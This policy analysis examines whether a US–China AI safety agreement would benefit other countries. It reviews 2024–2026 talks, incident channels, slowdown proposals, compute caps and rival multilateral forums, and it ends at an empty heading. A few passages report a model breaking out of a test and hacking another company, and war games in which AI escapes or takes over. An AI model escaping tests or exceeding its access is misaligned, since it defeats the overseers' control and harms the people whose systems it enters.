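# Would a US–China agreement on AI safety make other countries safer?

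## What the United States and China have agreed, and who is outside it

The United States and China have held occasional talks about the dangers of artificial intelligence since 2024, and the talks became formal in 2026. The two countries have most of the world's capacity to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. That capacity depends on compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI. A two-power agreement is an arrangement on AI risk between these two governments alone, whether or not it binds them. Every other country is an outside state. Some outside states, such as France, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, are middle powers, which have money, talent or control of part of the AI supply chain but no developer on the scale of the leaders. Most outside states are not middle powers and only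 use AI that others build.

Other countries have a stake in these talks because AI can cause harm far from where it was developed. Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that frontier models have already found software vulnerabilities that experts missed for decades, and that people could misuse a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Whether a US–China agreement would lower that risk for everyone else depends first on what the two have promised each other, which so far is little.

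A US–China agreement on AI safety is usually compared to arms control, in which rivals agree to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy, or how they use them, generally with some means of checking. The rivals don't have to become friends, but they do have to commit to something, so it is useful to judge the record below by whether the two countries have done so.

### The record, 2024 to 2026

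The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers it a failure. The American side brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, and the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a similar mismatch, in which Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the White House National Security Council and the State Department ran them as a matter of national security and technology.

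In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, credits this result to the May talks in Geneva. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons and does not address what AI may do in the warning and communication systems that inform that decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in the newsletter, thinks a total ban on AI in those systems is unrealistic and wants the two sides to agree on red lines instead.

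The two sides then held no formal discussion of AI risk between May 2024 and May 2026, according to aisafetychina. Donald Trump and Xi met during this gap, in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the result opens with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, retaliation against American chip companies and market access.

Accounts conflict on whether the next meeting, in Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, produced a signed pact on AI or only an agreement to talk. The official texts support the latter. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit does not mention AI, although it covers details as small as beef plants and poultry imports, and the White House is unlikely to have left out a signed AI pact. Four days after the summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had "agreed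 to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports no further commitment.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, probably contributed to the confusion by calling talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. According to aisafetychina, he also said the talks were meant to stop powerful AI models from reaching non-state actors, which would include criminals and terrorists. The Chinese announcement did not include this purpose. Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

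They took about eighteen. On 20 September Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks, where the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues" (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The choice of forum is a little odd, because security officials and diplomats led for the United States in 2024, but in 2026 the Treasury led, at a meeting mainly about tariffs. Two months before the meeting, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had urged both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts.

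Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September, and each government then published its own account. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, set the two wordings side by side. They match almost clause for clause, with these differences:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
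| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI, whereas researchers usually use the word to mean machines far beyond human ability. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The two versions agree on substance, and both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents.

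Neither government has publicly defined an incident. The American fact sheet does not define the word, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, although American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. It is also unclear what notice each side would give the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

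There appears to be no public record of the November exchange taking place as a separate session. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports that Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two countries were still setting up the dialogue. His remark fits the Chinese wording of September better than the American one. He expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he hoped the talks would cover ways of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgement in command.

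Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not report a session of the dialogue. So either the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange, or the officials met quietly, or the first scheduled date was pushed back.

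Only the United States has publicly described the main result of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. He variously said "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the narrower wording would leave a single drone free to choose its target. The Chinese account includes only Xi's general statement about human control and does not mention the military. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It is best read as an oral understanding. The next chance to write it down is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

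### Who is outside

No other country took part in any of this, and neither September text gives third countries a way to receive alerts, send them, or join later. This is partly deliberate on the American side. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the Washington summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan notes that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

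China publicly takes the opposite position. At Geneva in 2024, its delegation wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. In November 2026, after the United States had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of all humanity and objected to closed, exclusive circles (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service, 2026). Yet Beijing has accepted a bilateral dialogue and channel on the same terms as Washington, so in practice other countries are outside these talks, whatever either government says about who should take part.

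### Three kinds of agreement

"AI safety agreement" can mean quite different things, and outside states have different reasons to welcome or fear each.

An *incident channel* lets one party warn or question the other about a dangerous event. In the aisafetychina collection, Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, supports having one because a country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If a phone call prevents a clash between the United States and China, then Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines benefit without signing or giving up anything, but they do not receive warnings themselves.

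A *denial agreement* commits the two parties to act jointly to keep a dangerous capability from others. Bessent's stated aim in May was of this kind. Outside states would also like to keep terrorists from getting a model that can design weapons or break into banks. But one obvious step would be to stop the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and that would also cut off universities and firms in countries that cannot build their own. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, another of the experts in that collection, warned that security should not become an all-purpose excuse for restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

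A *restraint agreement* limits what the two parties themselves develop. Several proposed treaties would have them cap the compute used in a training run, for instance, or pause work above some level of capability. If frontier AI is itself the danger, this kind of agreement protects outside states most. It also gives them the most opportunity to undermine it, because others can catch up while the leaders hold back.

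The two governments have promised only one of these, the incident channel, and have not yet built it. None of the official texts contains a joint denial measure. The United States does restrict China's access to advanced chips, and tightened those rules three days before Shenzhen, but it did so on its own and against China. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The only slowing that month came from companies. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) describes decisions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, to hold back some of their work, though one of them also warned that Chinese companies might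 pull ahead.

The promises about nuclear weapons and major military action restrict the use of AI but not its development, so either government could keep both promises while building the most powerful system it can.

### Stabilizing or brittle

For outside states, a two-power agreement is stabilizing if it lowers the risk they face and keeps doing so as circumstances change. It is brittle if it works only while the conditions under which it was signed last, for example while nobody else can build frontier AI. Four tests help to tell whether an agreement is stabilizing or brittle.

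1. **Do the two parties keep the agreement?** This depends on whether each would notice if the other cheated, and on whether it could respond in time.
2. **Can outside states undo it?** Third-country defection is the case where an outside state, or a firm in one, does what the two parties have agreed not to do.
3. **Do outside states gain from it?** Any effect on states that did not sign, good or bad, is a spillover.
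4. **Does it survive new entrants and cheaper technology?** AI abilities spread from those who first had them through published research, open weights, theft and cheaper training, a process known as capability diffusion.

A denial agreement would pass the first test but fail the third if two rivals carried it out faithfully and it left everyone else poorer and no safer.

The existing agreements have modest results. Outside states gain a little from the incident channel and can hardly undo it. It is hard to tell whether the two countries are keeping to it, since neither has defined what it must report. The channel will also become less useful once a serious incident can begin with a developer in a third country, because it will reach only some of the people who need to talk. The promise on nuclear weapons has a similar limit. The existence of seven other nuclear-armed states does not weaken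 it, but it does not bind them, which is why Sun has proposed extending it to Britain, France and Russia.

A restraint agreement would offer outside states much more, but the second and fourth tests would be much harder for it to pass. Most of the disagreement over two-power agreements is about whether one could pass those two tests.

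## The case for starting with two powers

The people who have worked out a US–China restraint agreement in most detail want the two countries to settle the main terms first and then bring in other governments, which they expect to happen before long. Their reasons concern where AI capacity is, who could ruin a wider deal, how hard it is to negotiate with many governments at once, and how much time is left.

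### Why two, and why first

Nearly all frontier AI comes from American and Chinese companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably overtake them in a couple of years. The two countries' shares of the world's compute are less certain. Neither government has declared how many AI chips its country holds, and China's may be unable to count its own because of smuggling. The United States has more than China, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026).

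Chip production is less neatly divided between the two powers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that only a few factories can produce advanced AI chips, and that all of them are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The most important belong to TSMC in Taiwan, whose government might dispute that it runs a client state. Kokotajlo, however, thinks the two powers would have to consult the chip-making countries from the beginning.

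Either power can also defeat any agreement that leaves it out. Scher and colleagues think that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Officials reason the same way. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause."

Kokotajlo partly disputes this. Chinese developers copy ideas that American companies publish or leak, and train their models on the output of American ones, so he expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. If he is right, some restraint could begin before any deal. A long halt would still need both countries, because Chinese developers could continue to advance AI on their own even with no new American work to copy.

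Bargaining is easier with fewer parties. Two governments have one relationship to manage, while ten have forty-five, and if every member must approve a change, any one of them can block it. Being able to change the agreement matters more for AI than for most treaties, because a limit that is sensible this year may be too loose the next. Scher and colleagues therefore want as few parties as possible to have a say over amendments, even as membership grows. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, a risk that presumably rises with each government that sends inspectors.

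Inspection is practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-tech method that could start at once, in which foreign inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Checking what the chips are doing would take longer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing purpose-built hardware. Governments would have to let rivals' inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

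Another reason to start with two powers is that time may be short. Kokotajlo sees a 50% chance that AI will take over the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028, and he expects progress to speed up sharply after that. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates range from 2028 to 2033. They warn that delay makes an agreement harder, as chips spread and the supply chain becomes less concentrated.

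Short timelines count against these proposals too. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready, and in Kokotajlo's own scenario the deal begins in 2029, after his median date. His team has run about a hundred war games. In many of them the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually after an AI had escaped. War games run by people with a strong view are weak evidence of what governments would do, but these results explain why he wants a plan ready before the emergency.

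### Plan A: slow down together

Kokotajlo's organisation, the nonprofit AI Futures Project, published its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown", and Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal.

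The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. Large data centres are hard to hide, and sales records would lead investigators to most of the chips held elsewhere. Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks for himself, gives the team's estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. All the chips they found would go to licensed data centres, where each side could audit the other.

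There would be two kinds of data centre. Those that serve customers would stay private, with slow connections between the chips so that nobody could train models there efficiently. In the data centres used for research and training, developers would publish what they do, including how they build each model and try to make it safe. They would keep only the trained parameters secret, so that terrorists could not download a model and strip out its safeguards.

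Development would stop for about six months in 2029 while inspectors set up the checks. It would then continue under a ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI was roughly as good as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to control anything smarter. The pause could last as long as that took. Even so, the authors expect the economy to grow so fast meanwhile that governments cap growth at about one doubling a year.

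Alexander reports the team's calculation that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that nobody finds would need more than a decade to reach rapid self-improvement. Kokotajlo argues more generally that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big open data centres to do it in a few months, which makes the present race look even worse. That is a good reason to prefer a deal to no deal, but if small clusters are that powerful, the deal doesn't work either.

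If the deal collapsed after several years, the race that followed would be dangerously fast, because the world would have far more compute by then. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the compute makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times the compute would make it about ten times as fast. At that speed, a race that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about five weeks.

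Kokotajlo's team proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's chips. A cruder option is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's in a crisis. The host countries would earn money and perhaps some influence, but if the agreement broke down, they would be the first places where the two powers used force. When asked whether Canadians would accept this, Kokotajlo said some other country would volunteer.

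Either side might refuse to sign. With open research, the United States would lose its lead in algorithms, though it would keep its lead in compute. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Washington is most likely to refuse the terms that most attract Beijing, while Beijing would see a deal that locked in a decisive American advantage as containment. Kokotajlo replies that negotiators can add and remove concessions until both sides are satisfied, but he has not shown that any version would satisfy both.

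The authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. Lawfare's podcast host said in August that Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI model broke out of a test in July and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo would still put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

Alexander thinks bringing in other countries "isn't strictly necessary", because none of them can do much with AI. Kokotajlo thinks the deal can't stay bilateral, and the plan's own terms support him. If the leading laboratories publish their methods under the plan, companies elsewhere will catch up faster, and their governments will have to join the agreement.

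### The 2025 draft agreement: stop

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, want a halt that could last for decades. They published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, which could admit other members later.

The main rule limits the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

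| Calculation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can already download both. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be fatal.

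Governments would also have to locate existing chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10²². The chip rule would therefore make it hard for one small group acting alone to carry out a secret run above the ban, but would do little to prevent unapproved runs in the middle band.

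A fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve, because the same amount of calculation produces a better model each year. The draft would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or that makes cheating harder to detect. Governments would enforce the ban with interviews and protection for whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the design, because inspectors can count chips, but researchers can develop a new idea with almost no equipment to inspect.

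The two proposals take opposite approaches to research. Under Plan A, a university in Brazil or Kenya could read exactly how the best models were trained. Under the draft agreement, the university would keep access to today's AI, but its researchers would have to give up some lines of work. The coalition would offer benefits to countries that refused to join before imposing sanctions or, as a last resort, disrupting their projects.

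Limits on compute alone failed in roughly two of Kokotajlo's war games. The players capped compute without checking what researchers did with it, and learned little about safety over several years. A new American administration then lifted the cap, and AI took over. The draft agreement includes far more inspection, but it too would have to outlast several changes of government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for it, and that it would mean giving up the American lead and useful technology and would cost industry money. They think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify those losses.

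### Talking without bargaining

Many people who favour US–China talks want something very different from either plan. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July 2026, propose that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, rather than to negotiate. The meetings would cover a short list of subjects: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Export controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

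Under this approach, each government takes precautions because it sees the danger for itself, not in return for something from the other. Both did this in 2024 when they affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander would not even aim for shared norms. Red lines might come later, once regular contact had rebuilt some trust. They also warn that if Washington used the talks to press China over its open models, Beijing would see this as a disguised attempt to hold back its AI industry.

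Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published shortly before the September meetings, begins from the same shared risks but goes further. The think tank wanted officials to ask openly whether the two countries could moderate the speed of AI development. It proposed five results:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings
- a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase it took from Chinese state television
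- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both sides would publish research on keeping AI under control
- a statement by the two presidents about the risk of losing that control

In September, the US and China promised a phone line and agreed on a date for more talks. They still lack the definition that the other steps depend on.

A modest arrangement of this kind would require almost nothing of other countries. They would not have to limit AI training, admit inspectors or trust the two powers to write fair rules, and their universities could keep their open-weight models. If American laboratories published better methods for controlling AI and Chinese developers built them into open-weight models, users everywhere would have safer software, even if China published nothing in return. The Center for American Progress makes this point in arguing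 that the United States should go first.

The agreement requires little of either power and gives limited protection, because neither promises to stop anything and developers in third countries aren't covered. If the main danger is a known flaw that one side has learned to fix, sharing the fix could help everyone a great deal. But if the main danger is the speed of the race, the problem will keep getting worse even as experts compare notes and understand it better.

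### Can either government keep a promise?

Even if both leaders wanted an agreement, they might have nobody to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap" because, in both governments, the people who know how to test frontier models are mostly different from the people with power over those models.

In the United States, the most knowledgeable body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It tests models only when companies agree, and it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies have more influence but a narrower view of the problem, and the Treasury, which leads the talks, has few staff for them. China has at least as many ministries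 and agencies claiming a role, and no evaluator with clear authority over frontier models. The Asia Society also blames this gap for the 2024 channel's failure to survive the change of president.

The talks could help to create the missing institutions, as the Asia Society hopes. It expects the process to take at least one or two years and to include technical exchanges, political oversight and a few narrow measures on risks that both sides already recognise. It sees chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as perhaps the easiest place to begin, partly because the US Energy Department has been running classified tests of AI models for nuclear risks since 2024. This argument is persuasive for modest talks, but a restraint agreement would need working agencies much sooner, especially if Kokotajlo is right about 2028.

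Kokotajlo proposes relying less on agencies. A small regulator may lack skill, or companies may capture it, but if research data centres publish everything, scientists around the world can look for dangerous work. Inspectors from several countries would check that the published record is complete. This would help a lot with a lack of expertise but very little with a lack of authority, because somebody must still order a company to open its records and shut down a project when outsiders raise the alarm.

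Governments can sometimes find that authority quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted foreign access to it and the company withdrew it from the market. Kokotajlo is encouraged by how fast an administration hostile to regulation changed its mind. But the government later lifted the restriction. Reversing itself twice in a few weeks shows that it can act, but doesn't show a rival that it will keep an agreement for ten years.

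Adding more countries would not solve this problem, because each new member with a frontier developer would need a competent agency of its own. A two-power agreement needs only two such agencies to start, but neither the United States nor China has one at present.

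## The case for bringing other states in from the start

Critics of a two-power agreement generally accept that no deal on frontier AI can work without the United States and China, but they object to the two countries writing it alone. Some say the two governments will deal with the dangers they share and leave out dangers that fall on other countries. Some say rules that depend on the two countries' lead in AI will last only as long as that lead. Others expect states that had no say in the terms to work around them. None of these claims follows from the others, so each needs its own evidence.

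### Risks the two would leave out

The critics' best recent example is the Beijing summit of May 2026. ORF Middle East, the regional branch of an Indian think tank, points out that the summit made progress on trade but not on AI governance. Within hours of the meeting, the US Commerce Department reportedly cleared sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. The leaders did not agree on how developers should test frontier models or when they may release open-weight ones.

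India, the Gulf states and several Southeast Asian economies had spent the previous eighteen months fitting their AI plans to American policy. They assumed that Washington would keep such chips from China and give its partners better access. ORF Middle East asks what they gained from those concessions. Washington tightened its chip rules again in November, which probably made planning harder. The episode shows how dealings between the two powers can change the position of countries that neither consulted, although it was not caused by a safety agreement.

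Governments elsewhere also have different priorities. Before a United Nations meeting on AI in July, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes a similar split. The major powers increasingly share worries about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. India and much of the Global South care more about who gets access to frontier models, and on what conditions. The United States and China have made no commitments to each other on access.

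*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the research body Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), suggests one reason for the difference. When foreign companies develop the AI, a country feels the harm while much of the benefit may go abroad.

The critics are probably right about what a bilateral deal would omit, but those omissions are not a strong reason to oppose one. A deal that prevented an engineered pandemic would save lives in Kenya as well as California, even if it did nothing for Kenyan software companies. The objection is strongest against a denial agreement, which could itself hurt other countries by restricting open-weight models.

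### A lead that may not last

Bessent said in May that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead". ORF Middle East replies that this ties cooperation to "a moving variable", since the American lead over China may shrink or reverse. The same reasoning applies to the lead that the two countries share over everyone else.

The critics disagree about how long that shared lead will last. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that a group of other countries could build frontier models within a few years. It also warns that the enormous cost of training favours whoever is already ahead, and that AI able to do AI research would widen the gap. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match the US or China across the whole range of AI technology, and that even a coalition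 could not match American spending. If so, the two countries' lead may last a long time.

A US–China agreement can become outdated if other countries keep developing AI. Suppose the two powers stop at some level of capability because anything beyond it is dangerous. A country three years behind could still create that danger by reaching the same level and continuing past it.

An agreement therefore needs a way to bring in new developers, as most people who want to start with two powers already accept. That need is a reason to include more states from the start only if they would be harder to recruit once the terms are fixed.

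### Going around the terms

According to CERRE, middle powers do not want to become satellites of two "digital empires". In June, Washington briefly cut off foreign users of two American models. To prepare for such a cutoff, Brookings suggests that middle powers stockpile advanced chips, use software that can move between cloud providers, and keep open-weight models as a fallback. These steps are meant to reduce dependence, not to evade safety rules, but they would be just as useful to a government that wanted to ignore a US–China limit.

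Kazakhstan has already joined both Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, and a new AI organisation based in China. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* quotes Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, as saying, "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence." Washington may try to stop other countries from doing the same. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which may never have been sent, telling partners that they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones.

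This is evidence that states hedge, which carries little risk when neither group forbids anything. Defying a safety limit backed by both powers would be far riskier. No outside government appears to have said publicly that it would defy such a limit, perhaps because none exists yet.

### A frontier project of their own

The most ambitious alternative is the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They want "bridge powers" to develop frontier AI together. These countries have skilled researchers, data and computing capacity, but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. A few shared laboratories would do the central work. Members would contribute money, computing time or staff, and receive rights to use the resulting models. Appointed managers would run the project day to day, because earlier multinational projects lost time waiting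 for every government to agree.

The partnership would start with much less computing capacity than either the United States or China. In October 2025 the United States had capacity equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and China had about 231,000. The other G7 countries together had about 79,000, roughly a third of China's total. These figures come from the research group Epoch AI's database of AI computing clusters, which probably omits some machines.

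Abecassis and colleagues project what it would cost to stay at the frontier by extending past growth, at 2.4 times a year for the largest training run and 1.9 times for the largest computing cluster:

| Projected cost, US$ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

A group of rich countries could afford these sums, but the projections may be much too low. The blueprint's notes cite a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that training runs will cost $5–10 billion by 2026, five to nine times the figure in the table. Each figure also covers only one run or cluster, and a serious developer needs many runs, including failed ones.

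Europe's building programme has also slipped. The blueprint relied on having five European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 specialised chips, by 2027. Brookings reports that the European Commission opened the tender only on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites, and that the first should start operating around mid-2028. Governments would provide up to €10 billion and hope for at least €20 billion from investors. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, about twenty times that combined total.

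The case looks stronger on talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or now work in one. But that figure would include a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California, so it measures how many researchers the partnership might attract and is a poor measure of how many it already has. Abecassis and colleagues think high salaries and a commitment to responsible development would bring many of those abroad home. Citation counts also favour older researchers, who may not be building today's models.

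The partnership would also depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, so Washington could slow or stop it. They argue that it would be worth having even if it never took the lead, because its members could negotiate from a stronger position and keep the two powers from setting the rules alone.

A successful partnership among other states would create a third AI developer, which could undo a US–China restraint agreement by continuing to build during a pause. Its members would have a strong claim to help write the terms if they offered to stop too.

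CERRE makes a less expensive proposal, that the European Union agree common rules with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore, and use competition law to prevent a few companies from dominating AI. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, and would probably welcome its call for moderate regulation more than its call for tougher competition enforcement.

### Two forums and what they can bind

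The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society. The meeting covered AI's opportunities, unequal access to AI, safety and human rights. A separate panel of 40 scientists presented evidence, but its chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise its work. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

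Countries can raise concerns at the Dialogue, but it has no power over any government or company. CERRE notes that UN discussions of this kind have so far produced no legal instrument on AI, and that states would have to ratify and implement any such instrument. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. That schedule is slow if AI takes over AI research as soon as Kokotajlo expects.

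Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among policy experts in late July. Several saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, though others found it abstract. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. If they are right, the General Assembly, the widest forum, depends on the bilateral relationship that its supporters hope it can improve on.

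China has sponsored a different body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the signatories. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil and reports that ten of the 29 were African. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Togo and Dominica, signed at the end of July, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, a ministry spokesperson said in remarks carried by the business news outlet Yicai.

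WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its main tasks include aligning technical standards and supporting open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. It also plans to train people and help developing countries obtain AI services. China was the first country to ratify the agreement establishing WAICO. Its legislature did so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

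Ratification makes WAICO more formal than the UN Dialogue, but it apparently places no stricter limits on AI. The agreement covers the organisation's purposes, structure, membership and decision-making. Xinhua reported in July that joining would place no "unnecessary" constraints on a member's AI development and would not affect its cooperation with other countries. China can therefore host the organisation without accepting a limit on its own frontier developers. The experts in the July discussion thought WAICO was largely for show.

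It could still complicate a US–China denial agreement. China has offered the other members support for open-source AI, so it would have to explain to them why it had agreed with the US to restrict open-weight models.

### Can outsiders restrain the leaders?

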